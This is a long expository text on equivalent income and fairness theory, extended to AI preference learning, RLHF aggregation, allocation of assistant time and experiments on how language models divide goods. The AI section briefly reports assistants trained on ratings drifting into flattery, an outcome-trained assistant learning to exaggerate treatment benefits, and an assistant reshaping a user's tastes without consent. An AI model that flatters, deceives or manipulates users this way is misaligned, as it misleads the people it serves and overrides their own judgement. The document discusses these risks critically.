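The idea grew out of the theory of fair division. Pazner and Schmeidler (1978), in *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations*, call a division egalitarian-equivalent if there is one bundle that everyone would find as good as their own share.

The island auction gave Dina 9 bottles and 3 loaves, and Emil 3 bottles and 9 loaves. If Dina always spends three quarters of her shells on wine, whatever the prices, she would find about 6.84 bottles and 6.84 loaves just as good as her share. Emil, whose tastes mirror hers, would find the same bundle just as good as his. Giving both of them that bundle would take about 13.68 bottles and 13.68 loaves, but the island has only 12 of each.

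This method detects an inequality that the envy test misses. If Dina has 120 shells and Emil has 80, neither prefers the other's bundle. But Dina's bundle is as good for her as 7.8 units of each good, while Emil's is as good for him as only 5.8.

### From bundles to incomes

In the 1970s economists used a similar method to compare the incomes of people who face different prices. Fleurbaey (2008) writes in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach* that the method soon went out of fashion, partly because critics thought it arbitrary and not egalitarian enough. He argues that the theory of fair division answers much of this criticism, and extends the measure to matters such as health, work and security.

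Da Costa, Decancq and colleagues (2024), in *Preference elicitation methods and equivalent income*, give the general definition. A person's situation consists of an income y and a list z of everything else that matters, such as health and housing. The evaluator chooses a reference list z̄, usually the same for everybody. Equivalent income y* is the amount that makes the person indifferent between (y, z) and (y*, z̄). It follows that

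y* = y − W,

where W is the most the person would pay to move from z to z̄.

Suppose the reference is being able to get about freely, and Ada would pay up to 15 units for this, whatever her income. Her equivalent income is then her money minus 15, while Ben's and Cleo's are simply their money. Equalising the three equivalent incomes gives Ada 50 units and the others 35 each. Transport costs 30, so Ada will not buy it, but she finds 50 units at home as good as 35 with full mobility. The amount she receives depends on how much she values getting about.

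| What Ada would pay for full mobility | Money (Ada / Ben / Cleo) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 / 40 / 40 |
| 15 | 50 / 35 / 35 |
| 30 or more (so she buys the transport) | 60 / 30 / 30 |

The last row shows the division that gives all three equal capability. Ben gets no extra money for his tastes in any row, even though he is only half as satisfied as Cleo with the same money. He ranks combinations of money and mobility exactly as she does, and the method uses only these rankings.

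### Transfers that leave everyone worse off

Combining the Pareto principle with approval of transfers from rich to poor would be a simpler way to respect preferences, but the two can conflict. They are compatible if income is the only good, but with several goods it is often unclear who is richer. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, therefore considered only transfers in which the giver has at least as much of every good as the receiver and more of at least one, and which do not reverse their positions. They proved that approving of even these transfers conflicts with the Pareto principle whenever two people have different preferences.

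Ann and Bill, from the discussion of Rawls's index, can illustrate the proof. Ann values x units of one good and y units of another at 3x + y, while Bill values them at x + 3y. These numbers represent only how each ranks bundles, and nobody has to compare Ann's with Bill's.

| State | Ann has | Bill has | Value to Ann | Value to Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 12) | (0, 4) | 21 | 12 |
| One x moves from Ann to Bill | (2, 12) | (1, 4) | 18 | 13 |
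| Each gets an equally good bundle | (6, 0) | (7, 2) | 18 | 13 |
| One y moves from Bill to Ann | (6, 1) | (7, 1) | 19 | 10 |

Ann starts with more of both goods, so the principle supports moving a unit of x to Bill. Both are then indifferent between their new bundles and those in the third row, where Bill has more of both goods, so the principle supports moving a unit of y to Ann. By transitivity, the final state must be at least as good as the first, even though both people are worse off in it.

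The conflict remains even if the evaluator denies that the exchange in the third row is neutral. If Ann and Bill each received an extra tenth of a unit of x in the exchange, both would strictly prefer it, but they would still end up worse off than at the start, at 19.3 and 10.1. The total amounts of the goods change along the way. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that if the totals are fixed, the conflict disappears for two people but still arises for three or more. It does not arise if everyone has the same preferences, because a person with more of everything is then better off by anyone's standards.

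Fleurbaey describes a related conflict that involves no transfers. Ann has the bundle (3, 12), which contains more of both goods than Bill's bundle, (0, 4). But Ann finds (7, 0) as good as her bundle, Bill finds (9, 1) as good as his, and (9, 1) contains more of both goods than (7, 0). Suppose an evaluator holds that a person with more of everything is better off, and that exchanging a bundle for one the owner finds equally good leaves the owner equally well off. The evaluator must then conclude that Ann is both better off and worse off than Bill. The example is a problem for Sen's method of comparing lives by dominance, which seemed to avoid controversial judgements.

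Fleurbaey gives priority to people's preferences about their own lives and keeps as much of dominance as he can. Dominance can still apply along a single line of bundles, each containing more than the one before. To compare Ann and Bill, the evaluator finds the bundle on the line that each considers as good as their own, and the person whose bundle is further along counts as better off. Equivalent income uses this method, with a line that combines every possible income with the same reference levels of health, housing and so on.

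### Fleurbaey and Maniquet's way out

In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (2011), Fleurbaey and the economist François Maniquet develop social rankings of this kind. They keep the Pareto principle but weaken the transfer principle, for example by applying it only to people with the same preferences, or only when both people's bundles are on the chosen line. The transfers between Ann and Bill meet neither condition, so the evaluator no longer has to approve of both. The following table compares Ann and Bill along two possible lines, one containing bundles with equal amounts of both goods and the other containing bundles with x alone.

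| State | Equal amounts of both (Ann / Bill) | Amount of x alone (Ann / Bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.25 / 3 | 7 / 12 |
| One x moves from Ann to Bill | 4.5 / 3.25 | 6 / 13 |
| Each gets an equally good bundle | 4.5 / 3.25 | 6 / 13 |
| One y moves from Bill to Ann | 4.75 / 2.5 | 6.33 / 10 |

On the first line Bill is always worse off, so an evaluator who gives priority to the worst-off person approves of the transfer of x and rejects the transfer of y. On the second line Ann is always worse off, and the evaluator does the opposite. Each line gives a consistent ranking, but Bill may count as worse off than Ann even when he has more of both goods. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm regarded this as a serious fault. Fleurbaey answers that any method that respects people's preferences about their own lives will sometimes produce this result.

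These rankings violate independence. To calculate the 3 for Bill in the first row, the evaluator must know which balanced bundle he finds as good as (0, 4), and that bundle belongs to neither of the states being compared. Because the rankings use whole indifference curves (the sets of bundles that a person finds equally good), neither Arrow's theorem nor the welfarism theorem applies to them. This violation seems less serious than the one in Chang's proposal, where the ranking of two states can change when a third becomes unavailable. Here the ranking of two states doesn't depend on which others are available, but it requires more information about what people want.

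Even a weakened transfer principle can conflict with adding up equivalent incomes. Suppose two people each need one unit of y for every unit of x after the first, so that their utility is the smaller of x and y + 1. Each has one unit of both goods, and each good has a reference price of 1. Both have an equivalent income of 1, because one unit of x alone would serve them as well as what they have. If 0.2 units of x move from one to the other, their equivalent incomes become 0.8 and 1.4. The sum rises from 2 to 2.2, so an evaluator who adds up equivalent incomes would approve of creating an inequality between two identical people.

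A formula that gives more weight to the poor, but not absolute priority, gives the same wrong result if the transfer is small enough. Fleurbaey reports that any ranking that depends only on indifference curves, and satisfies both the Pareto principle and the transfer principle for people with the same preferences, must give absolute priority to the worse off of two such people. He sees this as a new argument for Rawls's priority for the least advantaged. The effect of absolute priority depends on how the evaluator measures people's situations. If the measure is how much a person's consumption exceeds the value of what they originally owned, absolute priority can even justify leaving the market alone.

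An evaluator who dislikes absolute priority for the worst off can end up accepting some transfers from poorer to richer people. In Fleurbaey's example, two people in fair health have incomes of 100 and 200 and equivalent incomes of 80 and 150. Moving 10 units of income from the poorer to the richer changes their equivalent incomes to 75 and 190, because the richer person would now pay much less for good health. Fleurbaey thinks the result is defensible, and that large effects of this kind are unlikely in practice if the formula is sufficiently averse to inequality. The example seems far-fetched, since people are usually willing to pay more for good health as they become richer.

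### Compensation and neutral reward

So far, equivalent income has compensated Ada for a circumstance and given Ben nothing for a taste, much as Dworkin would. But when people's incomes depend on both their circumstances and their choices, two principles of fairness generally conflict, as Fleurbaey and Walter Bossert showed in the 1990s. Under the principle of compensation, people who make the same choices should end up equally well off, whatever their circumstances. Under the principle of neutral reward, people in the same circumstances should receive the same transfer, or pay the same tax, whatever they choose, so that the government does not favour one way of life over another.

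In a hypothetical example, four workers earn either 20 or 10 units an hour and work either eight or four hours. Their wages are a matter of luck, they choose their hours, and taxes do not change those hours.

| | Wage 20, 8 hours | Wage 20, 4 hours | Wage 10, 8 hours | Wage 10, 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 160 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Same transfer for the same wage | 120 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
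| Same income for the same hours | 110 | 70 | 110 | 70 |

Compensation requires taxes and transfers to close a gap of 80 between the two people who work eight hours, but only 40 between the two who work four. Neutral reward requires taxes and transfers to close the same gap in both cases, so no scheme can satisfy both principles.

In the second row, each high-wage worker pays 40 and each low-wage worker receives 40. This is neutral, and it compensates exactly for low wages among those who work eight hours, but among those who work four it leaves the low-wage worker with twice as much as the high-wage worker. In the third row, everybody gets 10 units an hour plus a grant of 30. People who work the same hours now have the same income, but the high-wage worker who works eight hours pays 50 and the one who works four pays 10. An evaluator could also set the transfer in the second row to compensate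 exactly among those who work four hours, or use another hourly rate in the third.

Compensation and neutral reward do not conflict if a circumstance costs everyone the same amount whatever they choose. If every wheelchair user has to spend 30 on getting about and wants to do so, a grant of 30 satisfies both principles. If some would pay only 15 for mobility, equalising equivalent income gives them less than the others, although their circumstances are the same. The method therefore gives compensation priority over neutral reward.

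Fleurbaey and Maniquet looked for a compromise in a 2006 paper on work and consumption. They kept a weak form of neutral reward, which says that if everyone can earn the same wage, a government can do no better than leave the market alone. This led them to measure each person's situation by the hourly wage that would leave that person as well off as now if there were no taxes or benefits.

### Estimates from surveys

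The easiest way to find out what people would pay is to ask them. *Equivalent income and fair evaluation of health care*, a 2013 paper by Fleurbaey and others, reports a pilot survey in which researchers did this. According to Da Costa and colleagues, they asked 542 people around Marseille how much monthly consumption they would have given up over the past year to have been in perfect health. About a fifth refused or did not know. A fifth of the 435 who answered would have given up nothing. Some may have had little to spare, and others may have objected to putting a price on health.

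Larger surveys followed, including one of 2,413 French people that focused on hypertension and a Belgian one that also covered housing and ideal jobs. Some of the 52 participants in a pilot study found the question puzzling because they would have to spend less when they became healthier, and they expected good health to make them spend more.

Other researchers infer people's trade-offs from surveys of life satisfaction. They estimate how satisfaction varies with income and health, and calculate the loss of income that would lower satisfaction as much as poor health does. Suppose satisfaction is 0.5 × ln(income), plus 0.2 for people in good health, plus a constant for each person's temperament. Someone in poor health with 2,000 euros a month has an equivalent income of 2,000 × e^(−0.2/0.5), or about 1,340 euros. The constant cancels out, so a cheerful and a gloomy person with the same income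 and health have the same equivalent income.

This approach uses satisfaction scores only as evidence of what people prefer. It assumes that people report more satisfaction in a situation if and only if they prefer it, which nobody can test directly. The results are also sensitive to the estimated effect of income, and the equivalent income rises to about 1,640 euros if the coefficient is 1 instead of 0.5. Da Costa and colleagues note that studies which allow for the possibility that satisfied people earn more find considerably larger income effects. In one study of an urban regeneration project, the satisfaction method produced a much higher value for the project than asking people directly did.

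Comparisons based on equivalent income can differ greatly from comparisons based on income. Fleurbaey and Guillaume Gaulier (2009) adjusted the national incomes of rich countries for leisure, health and other factors, and obtained a substantially different ranking. Koen Decancq and Erik Schokkaert (2016) included health, social contacts, unemployment and safety in a comparison of European countries, and some countries moved far up or down the ranking. Romina Boarini and colleagues (2022) found that equivalent income, adjusted for unemployment and life expectancy, fell much more sharply than GDP per head in the Great Recession.

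It is less clear how much of this is due to respecting people's own preferences. In German data for 2010, measures that combined income, health and employment agreed closely with each other whether or not they relied on preferences, but only weakly with income or life satisfaction alone. This suggests that including health and employment matters more than weighting them by people's own priorities. However, the satisfaction method estimates preferences only for groups, such as older or more educated people, so it cannot show how much difference using Uma's and Rosa's own weights would make.

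*Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to years of life. It replaces each person's health, productivity and length of life with a shorter life, in full health and at full productivity, that the policymaker finds equally good. The length of that life is the healthy productive years equivalent. A policymaker could use it to compare treatments that prolong life with treatments that help people return to work. But it follows the policymaker's preferences instead of the patient's, so it lacks the main attraction of equivalent income.

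### Choosing the reference

Fleurbaey and others answer the charge of arbitrariness by looking for ethical reasons to prefer one reference to another. He suggests choosing reference conditions in which it seems reasonable to compare people by income alone, whatever their preferences. Good health is a suitable reference because nobody thinks a healthy person who greatly enjoys being healthy should pay more tax than an equally rich and healthy person who takes it for granted. Income alone is a poor basis for comparing sick people, because some mind their illness much more than others do.

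The same test supports full mobility as the reference for Ada. If the reference were instead being unable to get about, her compensation would depend entirely on how much other people value mobility. Suppose Ben and Cleo would each need 30 extra units to accept losing their mobility. Ada's equivalent income would be her money, and theirs would be their money plus 30, so equalising would give 60 to Ada and 30 to each of them. If they needed 45 extra units, Ada would get 70 and they would get 25 each.

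Some references, such as prices, are harder to justify. Fleurbaey recommends staying close to the prices people actually face, but allows an exception if the market unfairly favours some ways of life. If meat is a cheaper source of protein than vegetables, for instance, the evaluator could use reference prices that make both diets equally expensive. Committed vegetarians would then have lower equivalent incomes than meat-eaters with the same money. By the same reasoning, a reference price for champagne well below its actual price would give Ben a claim to compensation, so the dispute about expensive tastes becomes a dispute about which reference prices to use.

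The choice of money as the unit also needs a defence. In *Equivalent income versus equivalent lifetime*, Onder, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2022) compare it with years of life, using Syria before and during the war. Between 2010 and 2016, income per head fell from $2,806 to $1,215 and life expectancy from 74.4 to 69.5 years. With 2010 life expectancy as the reference, equivalent income in 2016 was between $1,071 and $1,140, depending on how much people value a longer life. The loss of almost five years of life expectancy reduced equivalent income by only $75 to $144 a year, because people this poor would give up little money to live longer.

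The evaluator can also measure the loss in years of life. A life of 36 to 47 years at the 2010 income would be as good as the situation in 2016. The overall loss is 59 to 62 per cent in money and 37 to 52 per cent in years of life. Both measures rank 2010 above 2016, and they always agree on the ranking when there is only one set of preferences. But when people have different preferences, the choice of unit can change who counts as worse off.

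### Adapted preferences

Equivalent income does not change when a person becomes more satisfied but her preferences stay the same. When Ada became more content with life in a wheelchair, equalising satisfaction cut her share from 48 units to 30. If only her mood has changed and she would still pay 15 for full mobility, equalising equivalent income gives her 50 both before and after. Fleurbaey adds that comparing satisfaction can contradict the judgement of everyone involved. Two people may agree that the first has the better life, but the first may be less satisfied because he used to have an even better one.

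But if Ada stops wanting to go out, she will pay nothing for mobility, and her share falls from 50 to 40. The method protects her when her feelings change but not when her wants do. Fleurbaey replies that the relevant preferences are the deeper ones people would express with enough information and time to think. Onder and colleagues similarly base their calculations on Syrians' preferences under normal conditions, partly to avoid preferences adapted to war. They also consider a child who cannot read and sees no value in school. They think this case raises doubts about which preferences an evaluator should use, not about the principle of respecting preferences.

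That defence of the principle is reasonable, but it brings back the welfarists' difficulty with informed preferences, since Ada may know all the facts and still not care about going out. Surveys are also an unreliable guide to people's deeper preferences. Da Costa and colleagues report growing evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the wording of the questions affects the results. They want researchers to help respondents think through what they want, which should make the answers more considered but also gives researchers more influence over them.

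### Is it still welfarism?

*Equivalent income and fair evaluation of health care* describes the approach as non-welfarist because relying on preferences does not commit an evaluator to subjective welfarism. Sen had made a similar point in 1979, but as a criticism. If two people have the same preferences and live in the same conditions, they have the same equivalent income, even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable. Fleurbaey answers that mood can be included among the conditions. A miserable person who would pay a lot to feel better then has a lower equivalent income, so misery counts according to how much that person cares about it.

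The method is still what Baujard calls technical welfarism, since it needs only one number per person. It also satisfies the Pareto principle, so Kaplow and Shavell's argument does not apply to it. But for the same reason, Sen's torture example may still apply. If the poor sadist and the rich victim are both indifferent between the food transfer and the torture, the evaluator is indifferent too.

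The answer depends on which preferences count. Fleurbaey's definition concerns people's preferences about their own income, health and other conditions, and Onder and colleagues, who defend respect for preferences, make an exception for antisocial ones. If the evaluator leaves out the sadist's wish to see someone else suffer, the torture does not make the sadist better off. He is as hungry as before and the rich person is worse off, so the torture is worse than both the food transfer and the starting point. This verdict requires a moral judgement about the sadist's wish before any calculation, and it overrides his full preferences, by which he would welcome the torture.

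## Satisfaction and resource shares as objectives for AI, 2020 to 2026

An evaluator who wants to leave out the sadist's wish has to consider the reasons for it. Developers of AI assistants also rely on people's preferences, but the data they usually collect do not include reasons.

The example of Ada, Ben and Cleo also works if they share 120 hours of an AI assistant's time each month instead of 120 units of money. Ada needs 30 hours to arrange step-free transport, which the others don't need. Ben is hard to please, so an hour brings him half as much satisfaction as it brings them. Equalizing satisfaction again gives Ada and Cleo 30 hours each and Ben 60. Maximizing total satisfaction gives Ben none.

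### How training pools people's choices

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same question. The developers then fit a reward model, which scores every answer, and train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. In the standard version, an answer with score r beats one with score r′ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r − r′)). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this model treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

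Suppose the three compare two answers to a question about getting to the clinic. One gives the shortest route, and the other also lists the ramps and lifts along the way. Ben and Cleo pick the short answer and Ada picks the longer one. The short answer wins two thirds of the time, so its score is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. This gap would be the same whether Ada merely likes detail or cannot reach the clinic without it, and whether she is the richest of the three or the poorest. If she had given up going out, she might pick the short answer too, and the assistant would then be trained as if nobody needed the ramps.

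When there are more than two answers, the standard method ranks them by Borda count, an old voting rule, as *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves. An answer's Borda count here is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer answer X to answer Y, so X scores higher. The developers then add Z, a reworded copy of Y that everyone ranks just below Y. X still beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so its Borda count is 0.55. But Y now wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with X and all of those with Z, an average of 0.725, and overtakes X. The ranking of X and Y depends on a third answer, which violates independence.

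Halpern and colleagues add that Borda count favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the averaging can also smooth away rare but important preferences. Ada's preference for ramps would be one of these in most towns.

The method uses less information than utilitarianism requires. Suppose one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but anyone who gives priority to the worse off will prefer the first. If each annotator makes one comparison, the choices will split evenly, as they would if every annotator were indifferent between the answers. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough, under certain conditions, to recover the distribution of preferences.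 A developer could then apply any welfarist formula, including maximin.

Pooling can even violate the Pareto principle. A reward model scores answers using a limited set of features, and one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons. In some cases every annotator prefers one answer but the fitted model gives the other a higher score, because scoring that pair correctly would reduce its accuracy too much on other comparisons.

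Some researchers do without the scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train the assistant towards a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in pairwise votes. This avoids forcing cyclical majorities into a ranking and gives the best worst-case guarantee for total utility that single comparisons allow. But it changes only how the votes are combined, so Ada's reasons still don't count.

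### When people choose what is bad for them

Critics of these methods have repeated several of Sen's arguments. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) observes that someone who puts career before relationships produces the same preference data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to correct for this by excluding choices made under addiction, or by estimating what people would choose without their biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide which influences to exclude, and that preferences cannot settle this. Welfarists who rely on informed preferences have the same problem.

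Edelman and colleagues prefer to represent what people consider worthwhile, and why, separately from their cravings and passing fads. They call such representations "thick models of value" and admit that most of the work is still theoretical.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, emphasise that people say they want accuracy and honesty from an assistant but tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on ratings produces flattery. Kazeev and Phan would instead train assistants for competence, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

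They also see a danger in judging assistants by results. If exaggerating the benefits of a treatment makes patients more likely to take it, an assistant trained only to improve health outcomes will learn to exaggerate. They argue that no improvement in outcomes should justify a lie. This rule protects people from deception but does not settle which outcomes an honest assistant should promote.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want assistants to support human flourishing, which includes health, meaning and close relationships. To avoid paternalism, they would let users decide which goals the assistant pursues. A user who wants help with a long-term plan could then authorise the assistant to resist her momentary wishes. This helps people whose goals are better than their habits, but it helps Ada less if she has stopped hoping to go out, because she would probably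 not choose mobility as a goal.

### Preferences that change through use

An assistant may also influence what its users want. Suppose it gradually gets Ben used to plain answers, until he is as easy to please as Cleo. Equalizing satisfaction then gives each person 40 hours, and everyone's satisfaction rises from 30 to 40. Arneson and Cohen would have paid for a course to rid Ben of an expensive taste he did not choose. Ben could have refused the course, but the assistant changes his taste without asking him.

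In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that training methods wrongly treat preferences as fixed. People have immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and general values, and these can conflict. All of them change with age and circumstances, and people form some of them by using tools.

They support these claims with decades of research in psychology, economics, sociology and human-computer interaction. To show that online platforms already influence people on a large scale, they cite several studies, including two experiments on Facebook. In one, altering what appeared in the feeds of 689,003 users changed the emotions they expressed. In the other, people assigned to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 American election became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The second experiment is better evidence against relying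 on people's choices, since they had been using something that apparently made them less satisfied, whereas the first concerns mood more than preference. Neither experiment tested conversational assistants, whose influence could be stronger or weaker.

If preferences change, a developer has to decide which ones count. Kanwal and Tran draw on a model by Carroll and colleagues in which an AI system's actions can change a person's preferences. In this model, learning from demonstrations favours a person's initial preferences, human feedback favours the ones they have after using the system, and recommender systems favour the ones they have at each moment.

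Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in the model. If Ben's present self would rather stay demanding, the assistant is not allowed to retrain him. But doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend it often.

Kanwal and Tran propose maximising a person's estimated well-being, subject to limits on how the system may change the person. One limit concerns conflict between someone's immediate wants and deeper commitments. Another requires that the person, looking back with their final preferences, endorses what happened. This second limit would not protect Ben, who by then likes plain answers and will probably be glad he changed. They also want safeguards against manipulation. Ben's protection would depend mostly on these safeguards, and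 somebody would have to define which influences are manipulative.

### Collecting preferences where the guesses are worst

Another line of work accepts preferences as the basis and tries to represent them more equally across people. Human feedback is expensive, so developers often ask an AI model to predict what people would choose. These predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, a method for deciding whom to ask.

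Their starting point is a pool of comparisons for many "personas", which are people described by short profiles. A small base model estimates the probability p that a persona will prefer the first of two answers. If the persona does prefer it and p was 0.6, the squared error is 0.16. Asking the persona reduces the error to zero. A persona's utility U is 1 minus its average error, so it measures how accurately the training data represent that persona's preferences. The method chooses which comparisons to ask about, within a fixed budget, to maximise

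Σ wᵢ (Uᵢ + 0.5)^ρ / ρ.

The weights wᵢ can favour a group that is especially important for the application, such as pupils who want guided practice instead of quick answers. The exponent ρ sets how much priority goes to people with a low U, whose preferences the data represent badly. At ρ = 1 only the weighted average matters, and lower values give these people more priority.

The errors are unknown before asking, so the method estimates them using three larger models. If their average prediction is q, the expected error of a prediction p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². With p = 0.6, this is 0.24 when the larger models also predict 0.6, and 0.32 when they predict 0.2. The method repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest estimated gain and updates that persona's utility. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure maximises the estimated total.

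Tests of the method used collections of synthetic personas and supplied the stored preference for each comparison the method queried. The table shows average utility, as a percentage, for the African collection after about 20 per cent of the comparisons had been queried. The favoured group is a random tenth of the personas.

| Method | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
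| No questions | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random questions | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| New method, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| New method, double weight for the favoured group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The method clearly beats random questioning, but the extra weight it gives badly represented personas has little effect. At ρ = −5, a persona with a utility of 77 counts only about 25 per cent more than one with 82, while members of the favoured group count double. The worst-represented tenth therefore does slightly worse in the last row than in the row above.

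Ding and colleagues then trained assistants on the resulting data. Using the settings in the last row, they recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement that a full set of true preferences would have given. But across four settings of the weights and ρ on two collections, no measure of the assistants' performance on familiar personas varied by more than 0.13 percentage points. Evidently, most of the benefit came from asking where the guesses were wrong, and the choice of whom to favour mattered little after training. In a small test, 13 human raters ranked the method's answers about the same, on average, as those of an assistant trained on all the true preferences. The raters judged whether answers suited the described personas, so the test did not measure whether real users were satisfied.

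The method is still welfarist in the technical sense. Apart from the group weights, its formula is a form of the generalised utilitarianism that Blackorby and colleagues favour, with one number per person. The weights allow other facts to matter, but the developer chooses them in advance and can do so for any purpose. Each person's number measures how well the data capture their preferences, not how well they are doing. If Ada has stopped wanting to go out and the data record this perfectly, her utility is 1 and the method gives no reason to ask her anything more.

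### Equal hours and a basic allotment

A developer could instead divide the assistant's time without considering satisfaction. Time is a resource, and according to *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020), the usual measures of fairness in machine learning also measure resources closer to income and wealth than to Rawls's full list of primary goods.

Like equal shares of money, equal shares of 40 hours give Ben nothing extra for his tastes and Ada nothing extra for her transport. Under equal shares, nobody can gain or lose hours because the assistant has changed their tastes.

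A basic allotment guarantees less. In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a powerful model's computing capacity to use, sell or give away. Suppose each person gets 20 hours free and the other 60 go to the highest bidder, Ben.

| Scheme | Hours (Ada / Ben / Cleo) | Hours left after Ada arranges transport |
|---|---|---|
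| Equal satisfaction | 30 / 60 / 30 | 0 / 60 / 30 |
| Equal hours | 40 / 40 / 40 | 10 / 40 / 40 |
| Basic allotment of 20, the rest sold | 20 / 80 / 20 | Ada is 10 short; 80 / 20 |

Letting people sell their hours brings the scheme closer to Dworkin's auction, but a free allotment of computing includes nothing like the insurance he added for people with disabilities.

Other proposals distribute ownership. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "universal basic capital", under which everyone would hold shares in AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood, whom it cites, see this partly as insurance, because nobody knows how AI will develop or who will profit. The proposal matters most if AI does all essential work, since nearly all income would then go to owners of capital. It would protect Ada against losing her wages, but she would receive the same dividend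 as Cleo and still have higher costs.

Government efforts to share AI resources have so far concentrated on researchers and companies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the proposed National AI Research Resource in the United States, which would give researchers access to computers and data through one portal, and the European Union's AI Factories, which open public supercomputers to European users for training AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to divide such capacity fairly between users as one of the unsolved questions. One survey found that most academics did not see computing power as their main constraint, while other studies found that the lack of it kept academics out of the most advanced research.

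Equal computing time would not guarantee equal help. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that what a citizen can work out with AI depends on which model they can run, who trained it and on what data. If the model worked half as well in Cleo's language as in Ben's, her 40 hours would help her only as much as 20 hours would help him.

### AI access as a primary good

Access to AI might count as one of Rawls's primary goods, because an assistant that can explain a contract or plan a journey is useful to people whatever their aims are. This goes further than the claim of the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued in 2022 that Rawls's principles of justice apply to AI systems that help to run a society's main institutions.

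The best argument for a separate entry concerns politics. According to *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, giving everyone one vote assumes that citizens bring roughly similar abilities to a collective decision. That assumption becomes less plausible if some can consult far better models than others, and a citizen with few resources may need access for the same reason that she needs schooling. This argument supports a guaranteed minimum of good advice on public questions, perhaps a few of the 120 hours, but gives no reason to equalise the hours that Ben spends having his letters polished.

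For most other purposes, income may already cover access to AI, because people can buy it. Listing access separately would add to the index problem, since someone would have to decide how much income makes up for an hour less of assistance. If access were the only good, the difference principle would apply to hours of assistance as it does to money, and Ada's 30 hours of arranging transport would not count.

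Using primary goods also affects who can have a claim. *Artificial Persons* (2026) stresses that, for Rawls, these goods benefit people by helping them pursue their ends, not by producing pleasant experiences, and concludes that they could benefit AI systems that feel nothing. If that is right, and such systems can be citizens with ends, the assistant itself might have a claim to some of the computing time. An evaluator who counts only felt satisfaction would rule this out, but one who counts fulfilled preferences might not.

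### How people and models divide goods

Experiments can show whether people choose satisfaction or resources as the basis for evaluation, and which one a model's answers reflect. Laura Weidinger and colleagues ran an early set in 2023, inspired by Rawls's original position. Participants chose whether an AI assistant helping a group should prioritise the worst-off member or maximise the total benefit. Those who did not know their own position in the group more often chose to prioritise the worst-off. The results are evidence about how people want benefits distributed, but not about whether they would measure those benefits as satisfaction or resources.

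Hosseini and Khanna (2025) came closer to that question in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*. They illustrate the options with three goods, which one person values at 45, 20 and 35 and another at 35, 40 and 25. Whoever divides the goods may also throw one away.

| Aim | First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction | third good | first good | 35 / 35 |
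| No envy | first good | second good | 45 / 40 |
| Best for the worse-off | first good | second and third goods | 45 / 65 |
| Largest sum | first and third goods | second good | 80 / 40 |

The envy test requires only each person's own valuations, while the other three aims require comparisons between people. Here equal satisfaction leaves both people worse off than the envy-free division does, so choosing it means accepting a considerable loss for equality.

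Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems of this type from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe and gave each one 100 times to four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. People in the earlier study often chose the most equal division. The models rarely did so unless it was also free of envy or had some other desirable feature. When a problem included money that could have reduced the inequality, only GPT-4o made much use of it. Without an instruction to be fair, the models tended to maximise the total.

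But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only had to pick the fairest division from a menu, they consistently chose equal satisfaction. Finding the most equal division is harder than recognising it, so the models' original answers may reflect what they could work out as much as any standard of fairness.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in newer models, although it put them in a different role. It asked seven models to judge their own share of a treasure divided among four pirates, and compared their answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same questions. When asked whether their share was acceptable, people said yes in 73 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the study, did so in 30 per cent. The models nearly always accepted envy-free shares, but the more advanced ones almost never accepted shares that met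 only weaker guarantees, which people accepted about half the time. On individual questions, the models gave the same answer as the matched person 55 to 67 per cent of the time, and the larger models agreed no more often than the smaller ones.

Every model also took more than 80 per cent of the swaps that would have benefited both sides, while people took fewer than half. Some people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most of the models never did.

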